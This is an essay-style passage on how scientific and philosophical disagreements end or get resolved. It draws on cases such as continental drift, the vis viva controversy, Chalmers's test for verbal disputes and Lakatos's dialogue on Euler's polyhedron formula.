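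Beauchamp and McMullin also differ on when argument has ended a controversy. Beauchamp requires the winning position to be correct, while McMullin requires only that the participants agree by their own standards, even if they are wrong. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, describes a case from medicine. At the end of the nineteenth century, doctors had two hypotheses about the cause of stomach ulcers, bacteria and acid. In 1954 a large study by E. Palmer seemed to refute the bacterial hypothesis, and researchers largely dropped it, although Palmer had used a method already known to be unreliable. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Even then, an Australian conference rejected their abstract, though it accepted 56 of the 67 it received.

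A doctor in 1960 would probably have called the question resolved, and would have been right by McMullin's definition. By Beauchamp's definition, it had closed by consensus, since no sound argument had shown the bacterial view to be wrong. But nobody in 1960 could have told from how firmly doctors agreed whether a sound argument had settled the question. As with Aberdein's "real winner", people can often apply Beauchamp's first category only long afterwards.

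Procedures can fail in a different way, by not ending the disagreement. In 1862 the French Academy of Sciences decided in favour of Louis Pasteur and against Félix Pouchet, who believed that living things could arise from lifeless matter. The controversy over this idea, known as spontaneous generation, continued for many years. Leibniz had already seen why a ruling may not be enough. Changing someone's opinion by force would require making them forget some things and pay attention to others, and no one has the power to do either.

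### Resolving a dispute and settling it

Argumentation theorists draw a similar distinction between resolving a difference of opinion and settling it. The distinction is part of pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument as a rule-governed way of testing a claim. *The Concept Of Resolving Differences Of Opinion And Its Practical Implications* (1998) reports that, on their account, people resolve a dispute when the arguments convince the doubter to give up her doubts, or when the defender withdraws his claim because he sees that it cannot withstand her criticism. If they call in a judge or referee, or negotiate a compromise, they settle the dispute without resolving it.

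Suppose a town is arguing about a bypass. The town resolves the dispute if the residents drop their objections because the traffic figures address them. A council vote would also settle the dispute, but it may not change the residents' opinions.

Resolving a disagreement is usually the better ending for learning, but that depends on which arguments come up. The 1998 paper is about town planning, where the people a plan would hurt most, such as children, the elderly and the unemployed, often have no voice in the meeting. Those who attend may convince one another of something that an absent person could have refuted. A professional planner who overrules them might reach a better answer, even though overruling people is less admirable than persuading them.

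Knowing when a discussion is over is also a practical problem. Krabbe (2007), in *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, recalls that he and his brother used to end their childhood arguments by stating an opinion loudly and adding "Bang!" This proved too easy, so they lengthened it to "Bang! Stop it! Period! No alterations!" Adults need a better way to end discussions, but it is hard to say what that would be. If either party may end the discussion at will, the other may lose the chance to reply. If the two stop to assess who has argued better, they will need arguments for their assessments, and the discussion starts again.

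The people arguing might agree to stop once somebody produces a conclusive argument. According to the philosopher Ralph Johnson, the premises of such an argument and the step to its conclusion must be beyond criticism, and the argument must survive every legitimate objection and be regarded as conclusive. Krabbe doubts that even Euclid's proof that there is no greatest prime number qualifies, since somebody could question its logic or deny that very large numbers can always be multiplied. If winning required such an argument, he says, hardly any interesting discussion would be won or lost.

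Pragma-dialectics therefore sets a lower standard. Before they start, the parties agree on some facts and on ways of testing premises and inferences. The defender succeeds if everything his opponent challenges either passes one of these tests or gets support from a further argument that does. Paul and Olga, for example, could have agreed to accept whatever an official crash test showed about his car. The result would settle the matter for the two of them, though not for all time.

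Krabbe concludes that a discussion conducted by these rules can never end in a draw. But van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who devised the rules, wrote in 1984 that both parties may keep their original attitudes without either being irrational. *Reasonable Non-Agreement In Critical Discussions* (2010) looks for a case that fits both this remark and the rules. It examines one offered by van Eemeren and two colleagues, in which two friends disagree about whether to go on holiday. One argues that they badly need to get away, the other that they have no money, and each accepts the other's argument as conclusive. But under the rules, anyone who accepts an argument as conclusive must also accept its conclusion. The friends would therefore have to swap sides, and the argument could begin again.

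The 2010 paper is right that the example fails, but this does not show that reasonable people must always end up agreeing. The rules can guarantee a result only because the parties have already agreed on what counts as evidence. The friends have not agreed on how to weigh a need for rest against an empty bank account. Scientists may likewise disagree about which methods to trust, and then they have no shared test to apply.

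### Solved, dissolved or resolved

In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal distinguishes three ideal types of exchange by what the parties disagree about and whether they share a way of deciding it. Each type ends in its own way.

A discussion concerns a well-defined problem in a field with accepted methods. As it goes on, the parties tend to agree that someone has made a mistake, but not on who made it. They can solve the problem with a proof, a calculation or a repeated experiment. For example, if two accountants get different totals for the same column of figures, they add it up again.

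A dispute also seems to have a definite subject, but it comes from a difference in attitudes, feelings or preferences. Neither party accepts that it rests on a mistake, and they share no procedure for deciding it, so the most anyone can do is dissolve it. A court may stop two neighbours from fighting over a hedge, but they will probably soon fight over something else, such as the drains. Some disputants come to see their opponents' position as a kind of illness and treatment as the only sensible response.

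A controversy lies between these. It begins with a particular problem but quickly spreads to others, and the parties turn out to disagree about methods as well as facts. Dascal's example is the correspondence between the economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. In one round, they began with the corn laws, which restricted grain imports into England, and were soon arguing about profits and interest, spending on luxuries, and whether economic theory should look for one cause or several. Malthus appealed to "repeated experience" to show that money wages never fall until many men have been out of work for some time. Ricardo simply denied it. No reliable statistics existed to decide the matter, and he thought it more important for a hypothesis to have general reasoning behind it than to fit the facts. Because they disagreed about how much experience should count, a single experiment would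 not have resolved the dispute.

Dascal nevertheless denies that controversies are mere clashes of taste. Each side piles up reasons in the hope of tilting what he calls, after Leibniz, the balance of reason. A controversy is resolved when the parties or their colleagues recognize that enough weight has gathered on one side, when modified positions emerge that the parties can accept, or when both sides come to understand what divides them. (This is a wider use of "resolve" than van Eemeren and Grootendorst's, because it includes cases in which nobody gives way.)

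Dascal then objects to the earlier lists, arguing that McMullin's resolution and Beauchamp's sound argument solve discussions, while McMullin's closure and Beauchamp's procedure stop disputes. Consensus and negotiation come closer to what happens in a controversy, but Dascal thinks they put too much stress on agreement. Some controversies end with the parties still disagreeing but having clarified the problem, exposed a difference over concepts or methods, or sent research in a new direction. The eventual answer is often one that neither side had proposed.

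Geologists had a controversy of this last kind in the 1830s. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, followed it through their letters and notebooks, sometimes day by day. Henry De la Beche reported fossils typical of the coal-bearing rocks in strata believed to be far older. If he was right, geologists could no longer rely on fossils to work out the order of the rocks, and prospectors might find coal in unexpected places. Charles Lyell and Roderick Murchison questioned the report at once. Over some eight years, each side had to change its position in response to the other's objections, until a new interpretation emerged that used elements of both. About a dozen leading geologists came to accept it, leaving a couple of dissenters who also disagreed with each other. The result was the Devonian period, which is still part of the geological timescale. Rudwick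 says the records show that neither original side won, and that the outcome was more than a compromise because nobody had foreseen it.

This supports Dascal's claim that a controversy can produce something new, but the geologists ended in near-agreement. For controversies that end without it, his evidence is that participants and later analysts regard them as productive. People who have spent ten years on a controversy have a motive to think so. A better sign would be that the parties can now name the observation or principle they would need to agree on, when before they could not. A controversy may not have ended at all if its parties still disagree. Perhaps only the exchange has ended, because they have nothing new to tell each other.

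### Who gains from each ending?

The lists classify endings by how they come about. The table below sorts them by what they leave people with.

| How it ends | What the parties gain | What onlookers gain |
|---|---|---|
| One side exposes a mistake by a method that both accept | One gets a corrected belief, the other gets the credit | An answer they can check |
| The evidence comes to favour one side without proving it right | One can move to a better-supported view, the other gains standing | A reasonable bet, which may turn out wrong |
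| Both sides move to an altered or entirely new view | A view that meets the objections to their old ones | Often, knowledge that nobody had at the start |
| The parties discover that they meant different things | Clearer terms and an end to a needless quarrel | Clearer terms, and a view of any real question that remains |
| The parties compromise | An arrangement that each prefers to deadlock | A decision, but little evidence about who was right |
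| An authority rules | One gets its way, and both may save time and money | A decision that is as good as the authority's reasons |
| Interest fades | Time for other work | Very little, and they may mistake silence for refutation |
| The parties still disagree but understand why | Knowledge of what their own view depends on | A better idea of what would decide the question |

Each way of ending a disagreement offers gains, but people do not always take them. An authority's ruling can even leave one side worse off than the argument did, as happened to Soviet geneticists.

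### Who won the argument about continental drift?

A single controversy can pass through several rows of the table. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. This would explain, among other things, why continents now separated by oceans have similar forms of life. Opponents attributed the similarities to land bridges that had once connected the continents, but they could not explain how the bridges had disappeared.

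Wegener's main difficulty was finding a mechanism that could move a continent. In the early 1920s Alexander du Toit supplied further evidence for drift, and later in the decade Arthur Holmes and others proposed mechanisms. Šešelja and Erik Weber have argued that, given what geologists knew at the time, the theory deserved further work. But many North American earth scientists regarded it as a dead end, and some ridiculed it. Research on drift largely stopped for about thirty years, until the idea returned in the 1960s as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of moving plates.

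By about 1970 almost all geologists accepted that continents move. Dascal points out that the decisive evidence came from palaeomagnetism, the study of the magnetic traces that rocks keep from when they formed, and not from the distribution of fossils, which Wegener had thought so important. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had long opposed drift, accusing its supporters of misidentifying fossils, underestimating how far animals can spread, and forgetting that similar forms can evolve separately. In 1971 he conceded that the continents had drifted, but added that the direct fossil evidence was still "curiously scanty or equivocal". He was amused to find four completely different explanations of the early distribution of marsupials, all based on plate tectonics and none, in his opinion, on a reasonable balance of evidence.

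When Wegener died in 1930, an observer of North American geology would have said that his critics had won. In Aberdein's terms they were mere winners, since the continents do move. Their victory at first looked like the second row of the table, in which the evidence favours one side. Over the following decades it became more like the seventh, in which interest fades and onlookers take silence for refutation.

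An observer in 1971 would have named Wegener the winner, with some reservations. Geologists had accepted his central claim, but as part of a theory substantially different from his, so the ending also belongs in the third row. His critics had been right that he lacked an adequate mechanism. Simpson did not think either side had won the argument about the fossils. Who won depends on which claim in the controversy is being judged, and for some claims the answer changed between 1930 and 1971.

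The parties' gains were just as uneven. Wegener got nothing from his eventual victory, while Simpson, who lost on the main point, ended up with a more accurate belief by changing his mind. Dascal thinks the old controversy helped prepare for the new theory by drawing attention to the possibility of drift and to the lack of a mechanism. Šešelja argues, however, that the contempt of the 1920s set the inquiry back, though how far is hard to know. Palaeomagnetism was poorly developed when Wegener was alive, so kinder colleagues could not have given him its results, but they could have kept looking for a mechanism. A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought drift had a 20% chance of being right and still wanted somebody to work on it.

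### Do philosophers ever agree?

Case histories are a poor guide to how often disagreements end, because historians prefer controversies with a good ending. Surveys of opinion help a little. In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the research index PhilPapers, invited 1,972 members of 99 leading philosophy departments to answer thirty questions, and 931 of them (about 47 per cent) took part. For each question, respondents could accept or lean towards one of the standard answers, or choose another reply.

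Bourget and Chalmers (2014) reported the results of a survey of philosophers in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* Respondents agreed most about the external world, with 82 per cent accepting or leaning towards the view that it exists and that we can know about it. About 75 per cent favoured realism about science, and 73 per cent favoured atheism. Opinion was more divided on whether the mind is physical, with 57 per cent saying it is and 27 per cent saying it is not. On whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, the two main answers got 39 and 38 per cent.

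*Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey that repeated the earlier one with a hundred questions and a much larger group. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 replied, about 23 per cent. Support for the physical view of the mind was now 52 per cent, and support for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, had risen from 56 to 62 per cent. Support for compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do, stayed at 59 per cent. Philosophers did not come close to agreeing on any of these questions in the eleven years between the surveys.

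Such totals are poor evidence of how many individuals changed their minds. If a tenth of philosophers gave up compatibilism and another tenth took it up, the total would stay the same. The second survey also covered a wider range of departments, so a five-point shift may reflect who answered rather than what anyone learned between the surveys.

Chalmers (2015) used the first survey in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* to argue that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists have. If they had converged as much, most of them would now give the same answers, and the survey shows that they do not. Widespread agreement would not prove that philosophers had found the truth, but they cannot have converged on it without agreeing.

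Part of Chalmers's explanation is that an argument for a major philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up too much. A physicist who rejects a well-repeated measurement soon has to reject a great deal else, but a philosopher who is told that her view of the mind conflicts with some intuition can give up the intuition. She still learns from the argument what her view commits her to. Chalmers therefore expects philosophical arguments to lead to more sophisticated disagreement (the last row of the table). He also accepts that philosophers make progress in other ways, such as drawing distinctions and showing that particular theories fail.

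One reply, which Aberdein also gave to the pessimists, is that people stop discussing questions once they are settled. A survey of live questions will always find disagreement, however many others philosophers have closed, just as a hospital's wards are full of sick people however many it cures. Daniel Stoljar (2017) defends a version of this reply in *Philosophical Progress*. He argues that a topic such as the relation between mind and body lasts for centuries, but the particular problems within it change. Scientists forget their settled questions too. Rudwick found that modern geologists had almost completely forgotten the Devonian controversy because its result had become part of their ordinary practice.

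The reply shows that the survey cannot measure how much philosophers have settled. A fairer test would start with the questions philosophers were arguing about in, say, 1900 and count how many are still open. The reply does less to explain why the big questions remain. Some of its defenders point out that whole subjects, including physics and psychology, split from philosophy once people found reliable ways to answer their questions. Chalmers answers that the new science often takes up the tractable questions and leaves the original one to philosophers. Psychologists can now measure how attention affects memory, but philosophers still disagree about how a brain produces experience. The contrast between philosophy and science is not sharp, however, because geologists agreed that the continents had moved while Simpson was still waiting for a good explanation of the marsupials.

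## When are two sides talking past each other?

Some of the philosophers who disagreed in the PhilPapers surveys about whether free will is compatible with determinism may have had no quarrel over the facts. Suppose one philosopher means by "free will" the ability to do what one wants, and another means being the ultimate source of one's choices. They could agree about everything that happens when a person chooses, and still give opposite answers to the survey. (Two philosophers who gave the same answer may also have meant different things by it.)

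A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises wholly or partly because the parties use a word differently. William James gave the best-known example. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing from the north of it to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he walks. James thought that once people made this distinction they would have nothing left to argue about.

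### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as wholly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some word and this is the whole reason for their dispute. The definition is hard to apply directly, because people often can't say what they mean by a word. He therefore recommends a test that does not require them to:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its obvious synonyms.
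2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence. If they can't, it probably was.
4. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, ban that too and repeat.

If two lawyers disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. But if astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may find they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and every other astronomical fact.

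Chalmers replaces the banned term "free will" with "freedom₁", the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂", the ability to originate one's choices. The philosophers may now disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which would be progress, since they can state that disagreement without using the term "free will". They can then ban "moral responsibility" as well. If they agree that determinism leaves room for some kinds of blame, but not for punishing people simply because they deserve it, their dispute was verbal after all. Another pair might disagree about the punishment too, so the same question can be verbal for one pair and substantive for another.

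People sometimes have a real disagreement that they can't state in other words. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. If they give up "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they may be unable to state any disagreement, but that doesn't show they agree about morality. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes, and suggests that "conscious" and "exist" can also cause them. People could abuse this exception by claiming to have reached bedrock whenever their dispute fails the test. Chalmers answers that few words qualify. If two people agree about everything else concerning a vehicle, nobody would think they disagreed deeply about whether it was a car. But philosophers disagree about which words qualify. Daniel Dennett holds that once we know what a creature can do, distinguish and report, any further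 question about whether it is conscious is empty.

### The force of a moving body

From 1686, natural philosophers argued for decades about how to measure the "force" of a moving body. Descartes's followers used mass times speed (*mv*). Leibniz used mass times speed squared (*mv*²), which he called *vis viva*, or living force.

Shimony's *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy* sets out the argument with which Leibniz began the quarrel. A falling body gains just enough force to climb back to where it started, and raising one pound by four yards takes as much force as raising four pounds by one yard. So a one-pound body that has fallen four yards has the same force as a four-pound body that has fallen one yard. But the lighter body lands only twice as fast. The Cartesian measure, weight times speed, therefore gives it half the force of the heavier one (1 × 2 against 4 × 1), while Leibniz's measure,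 weight times speed squared, gives them equal force (1 × 4 and 4 × 1).

A ball thrown straight up shows why both sides had a case. Suppose it has a mass of one kilogram, air resistance is negligible, and gravity slows it by 10 metres a second every second, which makes its weight 10 newtons.

| Starting speed | Time rising | Height reached | Weight × time | Weight × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 second | 5 metres | 10 | 50 |
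| 20 m/s | 2 seconds | 20 metres | 20 | 200 |

A ball thrown upward at speed *v* rises for *v*/*g* seconds and reaches a height of *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the time but quadruples the height. Multiplying the time and the height by the ball's weight, *mg*, gives *mv* and ½*mv*², which physicists now call momentum and kinetic energy. The Cartesians had the right measure if "force" means how long a body can keep rising against gravity, and Leibniz did if it means how high the body can rise.

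Jean d'Alembert, in his *Treatise on Dynamics* (1743), thought everyone should be free to use the word "force" as he liked. He considered anything left to argue about either futile metaphysics or a dispute about words, which was even less worthy of philosophers. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell agreed that the dispute had been "a mere question of words", and he describes how it divided friends. The Marquise du Châtelet's country house became a school of Leibniz's opinions, while her friend Voltaire read a paper in 1741 defending the older view.

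*Eighteenth-Century Attempts to Dissolve the Vis Viva Controversy* (Ariga, 2012) reports that historians have established that d'Alembert's treatise did not end the controversy. Historians including Larry Laudan and Carolyn Iltis have challenged the traditional story that he ended it by exposing it as a quarrel about words. Chalmers's test helps to show what else the parties were arguing about.

Without the word "force", they could still ask whether the total of mass times speed stays the same when bodies collide. Descartes had said that it does, whichever way the bodies are moving. Shimony gives an example from Leibniz in which a body of mass 3 and speed 2 meets a body of mass 2 and speed 3 head-on, and both stop. Descartes's total falls from 12 to 0, so his principle is false, whatever anyone means by "force". Counting motion in one direction as positive and in the other as negative repairs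 the principle, because the total is then zero before and after. Nicolas Malebranche, a leading Cartesian, held on to the original principle for years, but in 1698 he wrote to Leibniz that he could not make it fit experience. He would not have needed to change his mind about how bodies behave if the dispute had been only about a word.

Leibniz's own total also falls in this collision, from 30 to 0. He replied that the living force passes into the small parts of the bodies and is not lost. This was another claim about the world, and it was largely correct, because physicists now say that the energy of motion turns into heat.

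They could also ask which quantity was more fundamental. In papers that stayed unpublished until the nineteenth century, Leibniz accepted that momentum and living force are both conserved, but he preferred living force for metaphysical reasons. Momentum in opposite directions cancels out, so a world that conserved only momentum could run down and need God to start it again. Living force can't cancel out because it is never negative. Shimony concludes that d'Alembert had no answer to Leibniz, who had accepted both quantities half a century earlier and was asking a different question. D'Alembert might have called that question futile, but it was not verbal, because two people who used "momentum" and "living force" in the same way could still disagree about it.

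The controversy was therefore partly verbal. Nobody had to lose the verbal part, since physicists needed both quantities and eventually gave each its own name. D'Alembert also needed living force, and according to Fraser's *D'Alembert's Principle* (1985), the last chapter of d'Alembert's treatise is about its conservation. But the Cartesians lost the argument over whether Descartes's total stays constant.

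### Misreading without bad faith

Sixty years after the quarrel began, Kant wrote that Leibniz had rejected Descartes's law absolutely. The mistake was natural, because Leibniz had attacked the Cartesian measure in public and left his fuller view unpublished. Shimony can only guess why, but one possibility is that admitting momentum was also conserved would have weakened Leibniz's case, because people took conservation as a sign that a quantity was the true measure of force.

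Dascal's more general hypothesis is that arguers misread each other because each has to defend his own position while attacking the other's. Each therefore looks in his opponent's words for threats to his position and claims he can refute, and may miss a qualification that is neither. This can happen without bad faith. Leibniz's case fits the hypothesis only in part, since he seems to have chosen what to leave out. But Dascal also thinks that opponents who can reply do much to correct misunderstandings, and that a theory's meaning takes shape during such exchanges. If so, the start of an argument may be too early to ask both sides to define their terms.

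People also misjudge what others mean even when they have no position to defend. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked half of 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals and the other half about ten politicians. Each participant was given one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of other items from the same list. For each pair, they chose the item more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

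Participants repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. The researchers then sorted people with similar answers into groups, using a statistical model that favoured few groups and allowed for inconsistent answers. With up to about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. From this the researchers estimated that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. The chance that two people shared a variant ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

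Participants were largely unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and most thought they were in the majority even when hardly anyone gave the same answer. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (2019), three of the researchers had already argued that people overlook such differences.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the model found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

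Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for some words. These figures are puzzling because when a question has only two answers, at least about half of all pairs of people must match, however the group divides. The figures must therefore measure something other than simple matching, and the groups and the guesses are better evidence.

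A difference in similarity judgements is also a weak kind of difference in meaning. Someone who finds a penguin more like a chicken may be thinking of birds, and someone who finds it more like a whale may be thinking of swimming, yet both would pick out the same animals as penguins. The study suggests that people connect the same word with different things and expect others to share the connection, though it does not show that they have thirty definitions of "penguin". These differences matter more with a word like "fair", because people can't settle what is fair by pointing. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that when people disagree, "it may not always be about what they think it is". Cognitive scientists have since stressed that such differences easily stay hidden when people can point to the same chair or blue sky.

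### Arguing over what a word should mean

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over. People often continue anyway. Sometimes they are stubborn or don't accept that the dispute is verbal, and sometimes part of it was about facts. But they may also care about the word itself.

Two sides who seem to be talking past each other may be arguing over what a word should mean, each by using it in the way they favour. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) call this metalinguistic negotiation. In an example they take from Peter Ludlow, sports fans disagree about whether the racehorse Secretariat belongs on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides know how fast he ran, but one calls him an athlete and the other refuses to. Although they mean different things by "athlete",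 their disagreement is real, because calling someone an athlete honours them and the two sides disagree about who should be honoured.

One objection is that the fans would say they were arguing about a horse, not about the English language. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can negotiate over a word without realizing it. We could check by seeing which reasons change the fans' minds. If a fan concedes on hearing that the list will decide who gets into a hall of fame, he was probably arguing about how to use the word.

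Chalmers also accepts that people can have good reasons to argue about words. He thinks the dispute about Pluto is best understood as one about what "planet" should mean, given the word's role in science and culture. The stakes are higher with "torture". Suppose two lawyers agree on exactly what an interrogator did but disagree about whether it was torture. Chalmers's numbered terms would clarify their positions but wouldn't settle the case. The prosecutor needs a conviction under a law against torture, and agreeing that the interrogator committed torture₂ but not torture₁ doesn't secure one. Physicists could keep both meanings of "force" by adding a word, but the court has to apply one meaning of "torture", so one side loses. An argument about a word can therefore be closer to a zero-sum contest than an argument about a fact.

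### What if the two sides share no neutral language?

Chalmers's test requires the parties to share some vocabulary after they give up the contested word. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution always do. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called their theories incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun and the moon as planets, while his followers removed both and added the earth. Neither side could adopt the other's use of "planet" without also accepting some of its astronomy. Kuhn applied the idea to methods as well as words, so the two sides might also disagree about what counts as a good test.

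The astronomers can still disagree about whether the earth goes round the sun if they stop using the word "planet". Israel Scheffler argued against Kuhn that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, which is enough for people to contradict each other. Donald Davidson (1974) added that Kuhn explained in modern English what earlier scientists had believed, which he could not have done if their theories were untranslatable.

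Kuhn replied that he had never meant people can't compare incommensurable theories. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, but anyone can compare them as precisely as they like. He later limited the claim to small groups of terms that have no exact translation and that people have to learn together, much as they learn a foreign language. This version is more plausible, but it implies that patient people can stop talking past each other.

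His claim about methods is harder to dismiss. Malthus and Ricardo understood each other's words well enough but gave experience different weight. Dascal thinks we find out how deep such divisions go by studying the arguments themselves, because people show in their replies how much they have understood.

### Can an argument about a concept be settled?

Hume thought that if people argue for ages about some matter of common life, only ambiguous words could have kept them from an answer. In *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, Billon and Vellozzo develop this idea into an argument and then answer it. They call a dispute persistent if it has lasted long enough for everyone to share their evidence and weigh the arguments, while the available evidence has hardly changed. They call it pointless if arguing can't reveal who is right, because the parties mean different things, both are right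 by their own standards, or neither is right. According to the argument, if one of these best explains why a dispute has lasted so long, the parties might as well stop.

Billon and Vellozzo argue that some persistent disputes are about the best way to understand a topic, and that people can settle them. Their example is a controversy over functions in mathematics. In 1747 d'Alembert, who had dismissed the quarrel about force, derived an equation for a vibrating string. He thought it held only if a single formula described the string's starting shape. Leonhard Euler wanted to allow any shape a hand could give it, including the corner made by plucking. Mathematicians of the time generally thought of a function as a formula, so the two men arguably used the word "function" differently, but they also disagreed about which idea of a function mathematicians needed to describe strings.

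Nineteenth-century mathematicians found reasons to prefer the broader idea. Joseph Fourier showed that a single infinite series of sines and cosines can represent curves with corners or jumps. In 1844 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a simpler example. A V-shaped graph seems to need two formulas, *y* = *x* to the right of zero and *y* = −*x* to the left, but the single formula *y* = √(*x*²) gives the same graph. Whether a curve has a single formula may therefore depend only on how somebody writes it down. Mathematicians came to define a function as any rule that gives one output for each permitted input. They made this change without a new experiment, and not just for convenience, but because they had learned that the old boundary did not mark a real difference between curves.

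D'Alembert had reason to be cautious. A string has no definite curvature at a corner, so his equation does not strictly apply there, and mathematicians later had to broaden the idea of a solution as well. Mathematicians could also prove what each idea of a function would let them do, so their success does not show that philosophers can settle what "free will" should mean. Philosophers can ask, as Chalmers advises, what they want a concept of freedom for, but those who want it to justify punishment may have good reasons to prefer a different concept from those who want it to explain choice.

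## How can criticism improve a view instead of defeating it?

Mathematicians criticized Euler's claim about solids for more than a century. They showed that it was false as stated and ended up with a better theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this history into a dialogue between a teacher and argumentative pupils, which begins in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and continues through three more papers. The pupils make the arguments of real mathematicians, whom Lakatos names in the footnotes.

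The claim is about polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750 Euler noticed a pattern in the numbers of their corners, or vertices (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*):

> *V* − *E* + *F* = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The pattern held for every polyhedron Euler tried.

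### A proof and two awkward solids

Lakatos's teacher offers the class a proof that Cauchy published in 1811. For a cube, it goes like this:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so the flat network should have a total of 1, and it does: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
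3. Take away the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. Neither changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The total must therefore have been 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

A pupil objects that if he takes a triangle from the middle of the network, he removes a face but no edge or vertex. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof while the cube itself still satisfies the formula. The teacher replies that he will take triangles only from the outside. Even then, a badly chosen order can break the network in two, so he has to assume that a good order exists. (According to Lakatos, nobody proposed a proof of this until 1941.)

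Global counterexamples, which refute the claim itself, are more serious. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published two in 1812–13. The first is a cube with a cubical hollow, an idea he got from seeing crystals inside other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. It has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The second is a picture frame made of four strips of wood that meet at slanting joints. It has four faces at the front, four at the back, four round the outside and four round the hole, and its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

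### Five ways to respond

One pupil wants to give up the claim, since a single counterexample refutes it as well as ten would. That would be honest and would save the class from believing something false, but the formula works for a great many solids, and anyone who drops it will never find out why. The teacher compares his proof to the voyage of Columbus, who found something even though he did not reach India.

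Another pupil, Delta, saves the formula by redefining "polyhedron". He says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the frame, he adds that through every point in space, some plane must cut a polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane through a point in the frame's hole does this. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières made both moves in 1890. Delta keeps Euler's wording but learns nothing about the solids he excludes. A classmate suggests simply defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, so that nobody would need to investigate the subject again.

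Delta has a better case than his classmates allow at first. In the last of the papers, Lakatos has another pupil point out that Euler's contemporaries were not thinking of frames or hollow cubes when they talked about polyhedra. On this account, the critics stretched the word's meaning and then refuted a claim nobody had made. Delta is right about what the word used to mean, but he still can't explain why the formula fails for the frame.

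A more modest response is to list the exceptions. Lhuilier listed cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces, and he seems to have thought the list complete. Twenty years later, Johann Hessel noticed that two triangular pyramids joined along an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. A more cautious mathematician can claim only that the formula holds for convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it leaves out some solids that also satisfy the formula. A cube with a pyramid on top gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2, and pushing the tip of the pyramid down into the cube makes a dent without changing the numbers. A list of exceptions also doesn't explain why the formula fails for solids with tunnels.

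A defender of the formula can also reinterpret the counterexample. Kepler had described a spiky solid he called the urchin, which has 12 star-shaped faces, 12 vertices and 30 edges, so its total is −6. But you can also count its surface as 60 small triangles with 32 vertices and 90 edges, which gives a total of 2. This keeps both the formula and the urchin, but it also prevents us from learning anything about the formula from the urchin, whose faces can still be counted as stars. The geometer Louis Poinsot reported in 1809 that the formula failed for such solids. In 1858 he wrote that it held for every polyhedron, and Lakatos suspects that he had learned to see only the triangles.

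Lakatos favours asking where the proof breaks down. If you cut a face out of the frame, the rest still won't lie flat, so step 1 fails for the frame. It also fails for the hollow cube, because cutting a face out of one cube leaves the other closed. The teacher therefore makes the assumption behind step 1 a condition of the theorem. He calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra.

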